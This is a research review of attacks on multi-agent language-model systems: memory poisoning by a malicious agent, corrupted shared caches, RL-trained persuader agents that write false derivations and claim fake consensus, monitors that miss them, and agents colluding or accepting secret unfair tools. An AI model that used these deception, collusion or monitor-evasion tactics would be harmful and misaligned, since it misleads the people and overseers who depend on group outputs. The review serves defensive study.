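Agents have some reason to doubt public evidence, which usually comes from strangers, but records of the group's own past work may seem more trustworthy. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) cites the security organization OWASP, which defines memory poisoning as lasting corruption of an agent's memory that influences its later decisions. This can happen when a malicious agent writes false records, or when an honest agent stores something harmful from a web page or tool. A malicious agent may also behave well for a long time to gain trust before it adds anything false.

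*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) studies an attack that combines good work and sabotage in the same message. Groups of three agents debated each question for two rounds and then voted. If the answer was correct, the system stored the whole discussion, and before each new question it showed the agents the three most similar stored discussions. One agent was malicious and wanted the group to give a particular wrong answer to a later question. On up to three earlier questions, it helped the group reach the right answer but added a false note that applied only to the later question. The note didn't disturb the current task, so the group succeeded and the system stored the note with the rest of the discussion.

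Ahn and Chang used 100 later questions from each of three sets and ran all agents on GPT-5.4-nano. They compared the full attack with one in which the malicious agent only argued for the wrong answer, as in Amayuelas and colleagues' experiment, and one in which it presented the false note during the debate. In another version, the note was in memory but an honest agent had replaced the attacker before the question came up. The table shows how often the group gave the attacker's answer to questions it got right without an attack.

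| Attack success (%) | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker argues for the wrong answer | 2.4 | 18.1 | 9.0 |
| Attacker presents the false note in debate | 3.6 | 18.1 | 11.9 |
| False note in memory, attacker absent | 22.9 | 60.2 | 49.3 |
| False note in memory, attacker present | 32.5 | 79.5 | 79.1 |

The third row is the best evidence that the memory itself misled the agents, because every agent that voted was honest. When the attacker was present and pointed out that the stored note applied, the group's overall accuracy fell from 83% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, from 83% to 16% on TruthfulQA, and from 67% to 12% on the medical questions.

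Sometimes the agents followed the record even when it contradicted what they knew. When asked who said "Let them eat cake", one honest agent remarked that there was no reliable evidence Marie Antoinette had said it, but chose her anyway because the stored note matched the question.

Resistance to ordinary persuasion did not protect agents from the memory attack. When the agents ran on the larger open model Gemma 4 31B, ordinary persuasion succeeded in at most 8.9% of cases, but the full memory attack succeeded in 88% to 93%. Ahn and Chang also found that the honest Gemma agents gave the attacker's answer an average probability of 61% after reading the poisoned memory but before hearing from the attacker. The probability was 3% when the attacker presented the same note in debate without any stored record.

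Ahn and Chang attribute the difference to trust in the group's past success. That is plausible, but a note in memory also reaches every agent before the first round, possibly in several copies, while a claim made in debate comes later from one agent. Ahn and Chang also told the honest agents in their instructions that the system had kept each record because the group had reached a verified success. Repeating the experiment with the same notes and timing, but without that description, would show how much of the effect comes from trust.

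The attack has to get through three steps. On MMLU-Pro, the system stored at least one poisoned discussion in 98.8% of cases and retrieved one for the later question in 86.6% of those. When it retrieved one, the group gave the attacker's answer 38.0% of the time, for an overall success rate of 32.5%. On the other two question sets, the last step succeeded more than 80% of the time. The honest agents could often work out the MMLU-Pro answers themselves, which probably helped them resist.

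Retrieval would be harder in practice, where a memory could hold thousands of records. The memory in this test held at most ten discussions and returned three, so an attacker who chose three earlier questions at random would have a 71% chance of picking at least one of the three most relevant. With G-Memory, an existing system that organizes records more selectively, the retrieval rate fell to between 51% and 58%, and the attack succeeded in 22% to 40% of cases.

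This attacker must be a member of the group but needs no special access to the memory, because the system stores its messages automatically. It must also know a future question and take part in similar tasks beforehand. Checking whether the group solved the earlier task cannot detect the attack, since the group did solve it. Having another model audit the discussions helped only partly: it flagged at least one of the three earlier discussions in 34% of TruthfulQA cases, 28% of MMLU-Pro cases and 3% of medical cases. A false medical note is hard to recognize without medical knowledge. Ahn and Chang don't report how often the auditor would wrongly flag discussions among honest agents.

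An investigator can at least read a stored record later and see which agent wrote a false note, but can do neither with the hidden states that some agents exchange.

### Altering what agents pass on without words

A language model computes sets of numbers called keys and values for each token it reads, and stores them in a cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that if two agents run on the same model, the second can use the first's cache directly and continue as if it had read the text itself. *LCGuard* (2026) lists several systems that communicate by sharing caches, including some that translate them between different models.

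*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) tested both the benefits and the risks. For each question, several specialist agents each held part of the evidence. Each specialist sent its cache and a short written message to a coordinator, which gave the final answer. A comparison version used only the written messages.

With the small model Qwen3-4B and no attacker, passing caches raised the number of exactly correct answers from 15 of 65 (23.1%) to 22 (33.8%). This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but larger tests also support an improvement. On 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from more than one document, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 24.4% to 45.0%.

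The caches averaged 279 megabytes per question on the first test, while the text version sent only short summaries, so some of the benefit may come from sending more information rather than from sending it as caches. However, a single agent that read all the evidence as text got only 18 of the 65 questions right, which counts against that explanation.

Brito and Baquero then attacked one specialist per question. In the simplest case, the attacker controlled the specialist's written message and internal state, and told it to support a wrong answer. In other cases, the attacker overwrote part of the cache but left the written message alone. The most capable attacker also had a copy of the coordinator's model and used it to calculate which changes would do the most damage. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on the same 65 questions.

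| Attack on one specialist | Correct answers out of 65 |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Specialist argues for a wrong answer | 15 |
| Part of cache reversed in sign | 23 |
| Part of cache replaced with random values | 0 |
| Part of cache multiplied by eight | 0 |
| Part of cache optimized to do damage | 5 |

Corrupting one specialist's cache could therefore disable the whole group. The random and enlarged values left the coordinator unable to answer, but did not steer it toward any particular conclusion. Reversing the signs had no clear effect. The lying specialist did less damage overall, but the coordinator gave that specialist's target answer on 27 of the 65 questions.

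*Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that hidden states can carry the effects of an attack into runs that contain no hostile text. Altering the caches that agents passed to one another did more harm than altering states inside a single agent. The controls also indicated that random disturbances would not cause the same damage.

In Brito and Baquero's system, a verifier read the specialists' written messages and could exclude a specialist from the answer. It could not see their caches, so a specialist with a plausible message and a corrupted cache could pass. Even with the verifier, the group got only 10 questions right after the random replacement and 9 after the enlargement. The verifier also rejected many honest specialists.

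Checking the size of the numbers in the caches worked much better against crude changes, catching the corrupted specialist on all 65 questions in both of those attacks with no false alarms. But it caught none of the 65 optimized caches, because the attacker had kept their values at a normal size.

To corrupt a cache, an attacker must control the specialist's software or a machine that stores or carries the cache, which is much harder than posting on a social network or joining a debate. Brito and Baquero added a cryptographic seal that ties each cache to its sender, its written message and its exact contents. The seal can expose a change made after an honest specialist has sent its cache, provided the attacker does not have the key. But a malicious specialist can corrupt its cache before sealing it, and the coordinator will accept it as genuine.

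## Does training make an attacker more effective?

Most of the attackers described so far were ordinary models given hostile instructions. There are three ways to strengthen such an attacker. The easiest is to have it draft several messages and send the one that looks most persuasive, which leaves the model unchanged. The second is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters over many trial games so that it earns more of some reward, such as points for misleading the group. The third changes the parameters without trial games, by training the model to prefer one style of answer or by editing a fact stored in it.

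### Two early attempts

Choosing among messages is called best-of-N. In the 2024 version by Amayuelas and colleagues, a second model compared each of the adversary's drafts with a stock argument for the right answer and picked the draft it favoured most strongly. On TruthfulQA, the accuracy of the GPT-4o group's vote rose by 2.6 percentage points during an ordinary attack but fell by 5 points with best-of-N. Agreement with the adversary still fell by 9 points, so the selected arguments may have confused the GPT-4o agents but did not persuade them.

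Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, changed parameters because their threat model ruled out hostile instructions. The attacker supplies one agent to a platform, which writes every agent's instructions. Before handing the agent over, the attacker edits its parameters so that it recalls a false fact, for example that the baseball player Kenny Lofton played football. The attacker also trains it to prefer long answers full of evidence, real or invented, to short ones. The finished agent pursues the group's task but is mistaken, so it counts as honest, and the malicious party is the person who edited it.

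Groups of five agents discussed each fact for three rounds. The table shows how often the four unedited agents ended up giving the planted answer, on two sets of 1,000 facts.

| Unedited agents giving the planted answer (%) | Vicuna 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: edit only | 23.1 | 36.0 | 47.3 |
| CounterFact: edit and persuasion training | 42.3 | 38.4 | 50.9 |
| zsRE: edit only | 29.8 | 18.6 | 37.3 |
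| zsRE: edit and persuasion training | 43.3 | 22.2 | 40.3 |

Persuasion training added 14 to 19 points with Vicuna but only 2 to 4 with the other models. A test on single agents suggests why it added so little with Gemma, which accepted 96% of the planted CounterFact answers when the message simply stated them, leaving almost no room for better arguments to help. Vicuna accepted 48% of bare statements and 87% when they came with evidence the model had made up. LLaMA 3 also responded to evidence in this test, so its small gain needs another explanation.

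The other agents also influenced the attacker. On its own, the edited Vicuna agent gave the planted CounterFact answer 98.6% of the time. After talking with the others, it gave that answer 54.4% of the time without persuasion training and 62.7% with it. The training therefore helped the agent stick to the planted answer as well as spread it.

### An attack as a series of decisions

Neither of these methods teaches an attacker to plan over several rounds. To do that, two studies from largely the same group at Tulane University treat the attack as a sequential decision problem. In each round, the attacker reads the task and the messages and answers of the agents it can see. It then acts by sending a message and declaring an answer of its own. The honest agents respond, which changes what the attacker faces in the next round. Each round t also brings a reward rₜ, and training searches for the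 way of playing that maximizes the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number no greater than 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Adding up the rewards allows for moves that pay off late. An attacker might, for example, concede a point in the first round in order to seem reasonable in the third.

Both studies use a consensus game in which three honest agents and one attacker stand at whole-number positions from 0 to 20. The honest agents succeed if all three reach the same position within ten rounds, wherever the attacker stands. The simplest reward gives the attacker one point for every round in which the honest agents still disagree. This encourages the attacker to prolong the game, but the reward is the same whether their positions are one step apart or twenty.

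*Persuasion from Within*, the later study, adds a small reward for driving the honest agents apart. This reward is 0.3 times the change in their spread (the distance between the two farthest apart), divided by 20. At the end, the attacker also gets +1 if the honest agents never agreed, or −1 and a small penalty for how quickly they agreed if they did. Suppose a game shortened to three rounds starts with the honest agents at 4, 9 and 14, a spread of 10.

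| Round | Honest agents' new positions | Spread | Reward for change in spread | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 9, 12 | 6 | −0.060 | |
| 2 | 6, 9, 13 | 7 | +0.015 | |
| 3 | 8, 9, 12 | 4 | −0.045 | +1 |

If we ignore γ and minor penalties for garbled or repetitive text, the attacker's total reward is 0.91. It would have been about −1.18 if the honest agents had all agreed on 9 in the last round. The small rewards add up to 0.3 × (final spread − starting spread)/20, whatever happens in between. They can never outweigh the final reward, so the attacker gains nothing by scattering the agents for a while and then letting them agree.

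Debate replaces the spread with the average probability that the honest agents give to an assigned wrong answer. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) supports this design. Persuaders rewarded for shifting a listener's belief during a conversation did substantially better than those rewarded only for the outcome.

### Practising on a copy of the group

Reinforcement learning takes thousands of games, and every honest agent has to reply in every round. Training against the real group would be slow and expensive, and the targets would see many of the attacker's failed attempts. A world model avoids much of this. It is a model trained on records of the honest agents' behaviour to stand in for them, and the attacker can play against it any number of times.

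*Persuasion from Within* uses a small language model as the world model. This model reads what an honest agent would have read and writes the message and answer that the agent would probably have given. The paper simulates whole games by replacing every honest agent with a copy of the model.

In debate, the world model's predictions of the honest agents' answers matched the recorded answers 82.7% of the time. The real model, asked again in the same situation, repeated its recorded answer only 84.7% of the time after the first round, because the honest agents do not always answer the same way twice. When an agent had just changed its answer, which is what an attacker most needs to foresee, the world model matched the record in 65.5% of cases and the real model in 67.6%. Simpler predictors that estimated the next answer without writing a reply matched it in 45% to 46%.

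The debate attacker still needed about 2,900 debates with the real agents, compared with about 52,000 live episodes for P-RL, a persuader that Bozdag and colleagues (2026) trained without a world model.

### A trained attacker that could not choose its words

In the first of the two studies, *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found little benefit from training. They ran the consensus game with GPT-4o agents, made each honest agent stubborn, suggestible or neutral, and played 50 games with each of the ten possible combinations. Their world model was a small network that predicted only positions. It predicted an agent's next position exactly in 53% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent's personality.

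The honest agents agreed in 95% of games with no attacker, 86% with a prompted one and 83% with a trained one. Sun and colleagues conclude that training made the attacker stronger, but the difference is too small to show that. Each attacker played 500 games, of which 430 ended in agreement with the prompted attacker and 417 with the trained one, a gap of 2.6 points. The standard error of the gap is

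√(0.86 × 0.14/500 + 0.834 × 0.166/500) ≈ 2.3 points.

The gap is therefore about 1.1 standard errors, or 1.3 if calculated from the rounded percentages. Two equally effective attackers would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

The results for each combination are no clearer. The trained attacker did better than the prompted one in five of the ten and worse in the other five. Against two stubborn agents and a suggestible one, agreement was 70% with the trained attacker and 92% with the prompted one. Against three suggestible agents, the prompted attacker did better, with agreement at 72% compared with 82% for the trained one. The evidence that training helped to delay agreement is somewhat stronger. Games lasted 4.9 rounds on average with the trained attacker and 4.6 with the prompted one, a gap of about two standard errors.

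The comparison also put the trained attacker at a disadvantage. The trained attacker chose only a number, which the software inserted into a fixed message, while the prompted attacker, which was not trained, could write any message. The two attackers therefore differed in both training and freedom of language.

### An attacker that learns what to write

*Persuasion from Within* removed this restriction. Its attacker, built on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, learned to produce both the message and the position. The three honest agents, one of each personality, ran on Qwen3.5-9B. Each attacker played 1,000 games.

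| Attacker | Games in which the honest agents agreed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.8 |
| Prompted | 32.4 |
| Picks a random position | 30.4 |
| Picks the end of the line farthest from the others | 24.4 |
| Trained to choose a position only | 23.2 |
| Trained to choose position and message | 14.0 |

The prompted attacker did no better than one that picked positions at random. Training an attacker to choose positions gave it almost no advantage over a one-line rule, which fits the weak result of Sun and colleagues. The attacker that also learned its messages did clearly better than both. Some of that gain may come from the learning method rather than the messages, because the position-only attacker was trained with a different method.

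These honest agents were also easier to disrupt. With the same mix of personalities and no attacker, Sun and colleagues' GPT-4o agents agreed in 96% of games. The GPT-4o agents wrote brief reasoning before each move, but the instructions for the Qwen agents forbade this.

The second test was a debate on 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, with three honest agents and one attacker. The attacker had an assigned wrong answer for each question and always declared it, so it could not give the right answer by mistake, as the GPT-4o adversary sometimes did in 2024. The researchers measured only the honest agents' accuracy.

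They compared their attacker with several earlier persuaders, most of them built to change one listener's mind. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) scores a persuader by the share of facts for which the listener accepts a false version. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter persuader to anticipate a listener's objections, and it outperformed the much larger GPT-4o by a relative 39.4%. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) studied persuasive adversaries in debate, and the comparison includes their version of best-of-N.

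| Attacker in the debate | Honest agents' final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9 |
| Prompted | 61.0 |
| *ToMAP* persuader | 60.1 |
| Best-of-N, Amayuelas and colleagues | 57.8 |
| Best-of-N, Kraidia and colleagues | 56.4 |
| Persuader from *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* | 53.5 |
| P-RL | 42.8 |
| *Persuasion from Within*, full attack | 25.4 |

The prompted attacker lowered the honest agents' score by 8 points, and the full attack lowered it by 43.5. Training alone does not guarantee such a gain, since the *ToMAP* persuader did barely better than an untrained model with hostile instructions. Its skill at persuading one listener apparently did not transfer to this group and these questions.

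One of the three honest agents was instructed to be extremely suggestible, but this can explain at most part of the collapse. Even if that agent was as accurate as the others without an attack and got every question wrong under attack, the other two must still have lost about 31 points each to bring the average down to 25.4%.

The attacker learned to write false derivations, assert its answer confidently and claim that the group had already agreed on it. In one debate, the agents had to say what Python returns for the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The attacker wrote that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 12 and announced a "final consensus". A neutral agent that had correctly answered 10 then praised the calculation and switched to 12. The honest agents had to reply in one to three sentences, which left them little room to check a sum. Agents that can reason at length before answering might not have made this mistake.

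The trained attacker was also harder to detect. A monitor that read each finished debate identified the attacker in 13% of cases, compared with 59% for P-RL. However, the monitor used the same model as the honest agents, so an argument that misled them was likely to mislead it too.

### Which stages did the work

The full attack combines several stages, and the researchers measured the honest agents' accuracy after each one.

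| Stage added | Honest agents' accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions only | 61.0 | |
| Training on messages that the world model rated highly | 57.1 | −3.9 |
| Reinforcement learning against the world model | 45.4 | −11.7 |
| Further training on situations from live debates | 31.9 | −13.5 |
| Choosing among eight drafts with the world model | 25.4 | −6.5 |

The largest gain came from the stage that required debates with the real agents. Practicing in simulation reduced the need for those debates but did not eliminate it.

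The last stage is a form of best-of-N, with the world model as the judge. Adding it to an attacker that was only prompted lowered the honest agents' accuracy from 61.0% to 55.2%. Their accuracy was 57.8% and 56.4% under the two earlier best-of-N methods, which chose among ten drafts using a general judge of persuasiveness. Predicting how these particular listeners will react may therefore help an attacker slightly more than judging persuasiveness in general. The last stage also helped other attackers, lowering accuracy under P-RL from 46.4% to 37.7% when both versions sent short messages.

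These figures come from one trained attacker, and another training run could produce a noticeably better or worse one. The researchers repeated the debates three times but trained each version only once, and progress during reinforcement learning was uneven. After 40 rounds of updates the attacker was no better than at the start, and a second version trained from a different starting point was stronger after 40 rounds than after 120.

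### A fairer comparison with the strongest rival

The main comparison, 25% against 43%, favours the new attacker because it had trained on MMLU-Pro questions and on the behaviour of the model it was attacking. P-RL had trained on TruthfulQA with other listeners, and used a slightly smaller and older model. The researchers therefore also compared the two on other questions, where each attacker could send only one short message per turn and could not choose among drafts.

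| Honest agents' accuracy (%) | No attack | P-RL | New attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (new attacker's training source) | 68.9 | 46.4 | 31.9 |
| MedQA, medical exams (neither trained on it) | 84.0 | 56.0 | 43.9 |
| TruthfulQA (P-RL's training source) | 65.6 | 28.7 | 25.6 |

On P-RL's own benchmark, the two attackers were about equally effective, although that test had only 50 questions. MedQA is the fairest of the three tests, and the new attacker led by 12 points there, but that lead includes the benefit of having studied the target model. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that an attacker gains from training on the group it will face, but it does not show how much of the gain comes from the world model.

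### Does the attack carry over to other groups?

The debate attacker worked well on questions unlike those it had trained on. On four new sets, covering common misconceptions, graduate-level science, logic and medicine, the full attack lowered the honest agents' accuracy by 38 to 53 points, compared with 4 to 9 for hostile instructions alone. The attack kept 89% of its effect under one rewording of the rules in the honest agents' instructions and 94% under another.

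The researchers tested other target models only in the consensus game, without retraining the attacker.

| Games in which the honest agents agreed (%) | No attack | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.5 | 43.9 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6 | 43.2 | 26.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 92.1 | 56.1 | 28.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 93.6 | 59.4 | 47.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94.1 | 78.5 | 75.3 |

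Training gave a clear advantage on four of the six models. On Qwen2.5-14B the prompted attacker did slightly better, and on Gemma-3-12B no attacker had much effect. Neither a model's size nor its success without an attacker predicted how well it resisted. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was among the best at reaching agreement without an attacker but had the largest drop when attacked.

The attack also worked on larger groups. With four to eight honest agents and 20 rounds, it cut agreement from 44–56% to 19–23%. Allowing more rounds helped only partly. After 50 rounds, 62–66% of attacked groups had still not agreed, compared with 36–48% of groups without an attacker.

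The attacker's place in the network mattered more. An attacker at the centre of a star network, where every message passed through it, reduced agreement among five honest agents from 24% to 2%. An attacker at the edge of a star with a stubborn honest agent at the centre could reach only that agent, and the group agreed slightly more often than it did without the attacker.

All of the debate results come from groups of three honest agents on Qwen3.5-9B. P-RL had trained with other listeners, so its results show that a trained persuader can mislead a debating group that runs on an unfamiliar model. The study did not test its own attacker against a group on an unfamiliar model or in a larger debate.

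### What the attacker had to know

The attacker in *Persuasion from Within* could not see inside the honest agents' models, but it had much other information. The researchers removed some of these advantages to test their effect.

| What the attacker had | Test with less | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Records of 11,528 debates | World model rebuilt from 3,000 debates | Honest agents' accuracy under attack rose by 0.3 points |
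| The honest agents' personalities, from their instructions | World model had to infer them in the consensus game | It predicted 29% of first moves instead of 59%, but did nearly as well from the second round on |
| The exact wording of the honest agents' instructions | Instructions reworded | Attack kept 89% to 94% of its effect |
| An assigned wrong answer for each debate question | None | Unknown |

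The first two tests are weaker than they look. The researchers used the world model built from fewer debates only to choose among drafts written by an attacker that had already trained against the original world model. They tested how well the world model without personalities predicted the honest agents, but did not train an attacker against it. Sun and colleagues did run an attack that had to guess the personalities. It guessed them all correctly after observing one game, and the honest agents agreed in 84% of games instead of 83%. That attack had so little effect to begin with that the result is little evidence of how a stronger one would perform.

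The records were also unusually helpful because many came from debates that already included a prompted attacker, so they showed how the honest agents respond to manipulation. An ordinary member of an honest group would have no such records and have to create them by attacking first.

Being assigned a wrong answer is probably a smaller advantage. Many MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so an attacker choosing at random would pick the correct one only about a tenth of the time. The researchers assigned the wrong answers at random, and an attacker free to choose the most tempting one might do better. The advantage would be larger on questions with four options, or if the attacker would otherwise have to invent a wrong answer.

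### When a prompt is enough

Training adds little when the honest agents already accept what they read. In 2024, hostile instructions alone lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 groups by 20 to 30 points, and Gemma 7B accepted nearly any planted fact stated in a message. Training also adds little when a simple tactic works, such as always naming the most distant number. In these cases, a defender can learn most of what they need from a prompted attacker, which is much easier to build.

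Training matters more when the honest agents resist plain instructions and the attacker has to persuade them with arguments. In the clearest case, the Qwen3.5-9B debate, a test with only a prompted attacker would have found a loss of 8 points, when a trained attacker could cause a loss of over 40. The effect also depends on what the training rewards. The malicious models that Yang, Ding and colleagues trained to give bad answers often improved a debating group's score, while those trained to change listeners' minds did serious damage.

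These results do not show how much training would improve a strong attacker. The prompted attacker in *Persuasion from Within* ran on a small model that may have argued badly, and the paper does not compare it with a large model given the same instructions. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) notes that leading models can already write persuasive text comparable to that of humans, which leaves less for training to improve. Honest agents trained on examples of the trained attacker's messages also learned to resist them almost completely, a weakness that a prompted attacker may not share.

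Developers may also produce a capable deceiver unintentionally when they train agents to be persuasive for ordinary purposes such as negotiation. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for shifting a listener's beliefs. After this training, the models made up evidence more than four times as often per game as before. Adding guidance on honest persuasion and penalties for misconduct gave the best compromise, but it was hard to reduce the deception without also making the models less persuasive.

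## Do agents collude when nobody tells them to?

To test whether agents collude on their own, researchers have to leave harmful goals out of the agents' instructions and training. But agents that cannot coordinate and have nothing to gain are unlikely to collude, so an experiment still has to give them an opportunity (such as a private channel), an incentive (such as a score), or a rule that puts them at a disadvantage if they follow it.

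Such an experiment also needs a comparison group without that opportunity or incentive, because ordinary teamwork can look like collusion. Two agents that privately agree on who does what may be cheating the rest of the group or just avoiding duplicate work.

### Measuring collusion by what agents choose

*Colosseum* addresses this problem by scoring agents' choices as well as their messages. In one task, agents discuss how to divide up software tickets, then each claims one ticket or none. A ticket that suits one agent's skills is harder for another, and duplicate claims carry a penalty. The framework can calculate the reward for any combination of choices, including those the agents did not make.

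An agent's regret is the reward it lost by not making its best available choice:

regret = best reward it could have had, with everyone else's choices unchanged − reward it received.

Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside a coalition minus the average regret of its members. If agents A and B form a coalition by sharing a private channel, and C and D have no such channel, the coalition advantage is the average regret of C and D minus that of A and B.

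| Agent | Reward received | Best available reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (private channel) | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| B (private channel) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| D | 7 | 9 | 2 |

A and B have an average regret of 0.5, and C and D have an average of 2.5, so the coalition advantage is 2. Both pairs earned the same average reward, 6.5, but A and B came closer to the best they could do. That could be luck, so the researchers compare each result with the same task run without the channel. If A and B had an advantage of 0.5 in that run, the researchers attribute a change of +1.5 to the channel.

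The measure can miss some kinds of harm. If A claims the ticket that C would have done best, and C takes the best remaining ticket, C has no regret even though A's claim left it with a worse one.

### A private channel and ordinary instructions

The main test covered 19 models. All the agents in a group had ordinary cooperative instructions, but two of them, chosen at random, also had a channel that the others could not read. Their instructions did not hint that they should use it against the group. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated the agents' messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. In a second version, the researchers told the two agents to maximize their combined reward.

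| Number of models, out of 19 | Ordinary instructions | Told to maximize the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 | 15 |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 | 15 |

Eleven out of 19 is close to what we would expect by chance. If the channel had no effect, each model's advantage would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and 11 or more of the 19 would rise about 32% of the time. Fifteen or more would rise only about 1% of the time, so the instructed pairs provide much better evidence of an effect.

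The paper's own significance tests support this. With ordinary instructions, coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19. The collusion rating rose by 0.51 points, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The channel changed what the agents wrote, but the tests provide no reliable evidence that they gained from it. This result is weaker than the abstract's claim that most models showed a propensity to collude.

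The change in language was also mild. In one of the paper's examples of unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that its partner take another, to "avoid duplicates and cover more ground", as a helpful colleague would. On one of the rating scales, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so an average rise of half a point may mostly reflect ordinary planning in private. With a smaller model as the judge, the ratings were lower and the effect was less prominent.

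The researchers acknowledge another problem: a private channel also lets two agents communicate more. The agents might choose better tickets simply because they can exchange more information. An experiment could test this by giving two agents the same number of extra messages on the public channel.

The channel did raise coalition advantage for one model, GPT-4.1-mini. When the researchers increased the number of random task set-ups from 10 to 50, they measured a gain of 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But they picked this model for the larger test because it had already shown a large increase, and the larger sample seems to include the runs that led them to pick it. They present the result as exploratory.

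### Plans, roles and persuasion

Even agents told to collude did not always succeed. *Colosseum* describes "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude but then choose actions that bring them little or no advantage. Agents running on Kimi-K2 did this in the ticket task. Letting them choose first made little difference, so they were passing up better choices that the other agents had not taken. A plain instruction to maximize the pair's reward gave the colluders a larger advantage than instructions that urged deception and manipulation.

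Across the 19 models, those whose messages became more collusive did not clearly gain more. Someone who reads only the messages could therefore flag harmless agents and miss others that benefit without sounding collusive.

The remaining tests also used instructed coalitions. In a hospital task, departments scheduled patients while one agent, the provisioner, controlled shared supplies. Groups without sabotage had an overall regret of about 0.04 to 0.09, where 0 is the best possible result for the whole system. Coalitions that set out to damage the system raised regret to between 0.16 and 0.30 when they included the provisioner. Coalitions of departments alone reached 0.13 to 0.20 with GPT models and 0.07 with Kimi-K2. The damage a coalition does seems to depend more on its members' control over resources than on their willingness to cause harm.

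In the ticket task, coalitions tried to persuade the others by presenting bad choices as helpful, claiming authority, or framing requests as an exchange of favours. The paper calls misleading help the most consistently effective, but in its detailed results this approach lowered the coalition's regret in only five of nine combinations of model and network, the same number as claims of authority. Its advantage was that it rarely backfired badly. Claims of authority and exchanges of favours sometimes raised the coalition's regret to more than 2.6 times its usual level, because the colluders all went for the same ticket.

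A third task, scheduling meetings, tested the effect of the number of adversaries. When they all repeated the same false claim, such as that a particular agent was away all week, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to their number, but the quality of the schedule changed less. When each adversary lied about a different agent, the other agents believed fewer of the lies, but the quality of the schedule fell more.

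### Offering agents an unfair advantage

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* tests whether agents would choose to have a private channel, rather than simply giving them one, in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and may bluff about them. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and the loser of a challenge risks elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river, and they can freeze one another for a few turns.

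The researchers offered agents either a private channel with one partner or secret strategic hints for the pair. In the standard offer, they told agents that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. An agent could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time, but both often accepted when the original description was replaced with a neutral one that left out the hostile language and any mention of unfairness. Four newer models, tested separately on Liar's Bar, also accepted far more often under the neutral description.

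| Offers accepted (%) | Channel, openly unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, openly unfair | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 58 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A stronger warning that raised ethical concerns about using the tool had the opposite effect. The larger models in the original group then accepted the offer at most 16% of the time, although three of the small ones still accepted 55% to 100% of the time. A real attacker would have no reason to include such a warning, so the neutral offers are the more realistic test.

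The models whose answers changed did not accept every tool described in neutral wording. Qwen2.5-72B always refused two harmless tools with neutral descriptions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never accepted one of them and accepted the other in 37% of cases. Qwen2.5-72B accepted tools that the offer described as fair and open to everyone, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused those too, so its refusals of unfair tools do not show that unfairness was the reason.

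A model that refuses to collude can protect a group even when another model is willing, because collusion needs a partner. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret hints but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of the alliances GPT-4.1 sought were formed.

The researchers also had four small models keep playing after accepting. In Liar's Bar, partners challenged 31% of the time with a private channel and 98% without it, and their score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game with the channel. The partners worked out much of this themselves, and about 74% of their private messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. The secret hints are weaker evidence of unprompted collusion, because agents that followed them were obeying an instruction not to challenge their partners.

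In Cleanup, the other players' average score fell from 5.5 to 0.3 after the channel opened, but the partners' own score did not rise. This result fits less well with Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion, which requires every colluder to gain.

Whether accepting a tool is misconduct depends on how an agent understands the game. Liar's Bar rewards deception, and the standard offer presented the tool as the game designer's choice, so an agent might treat it as part of the rules. Most models still accepted when the offer no longer mentioned the designer, though GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell to 52%. The researchers count refusal as the right answer because the other players did not agree to the tool and could not detect it. That standard is reasonable for agents that act for real people, but a game about bluffing is a poor test of whether agents follow it.

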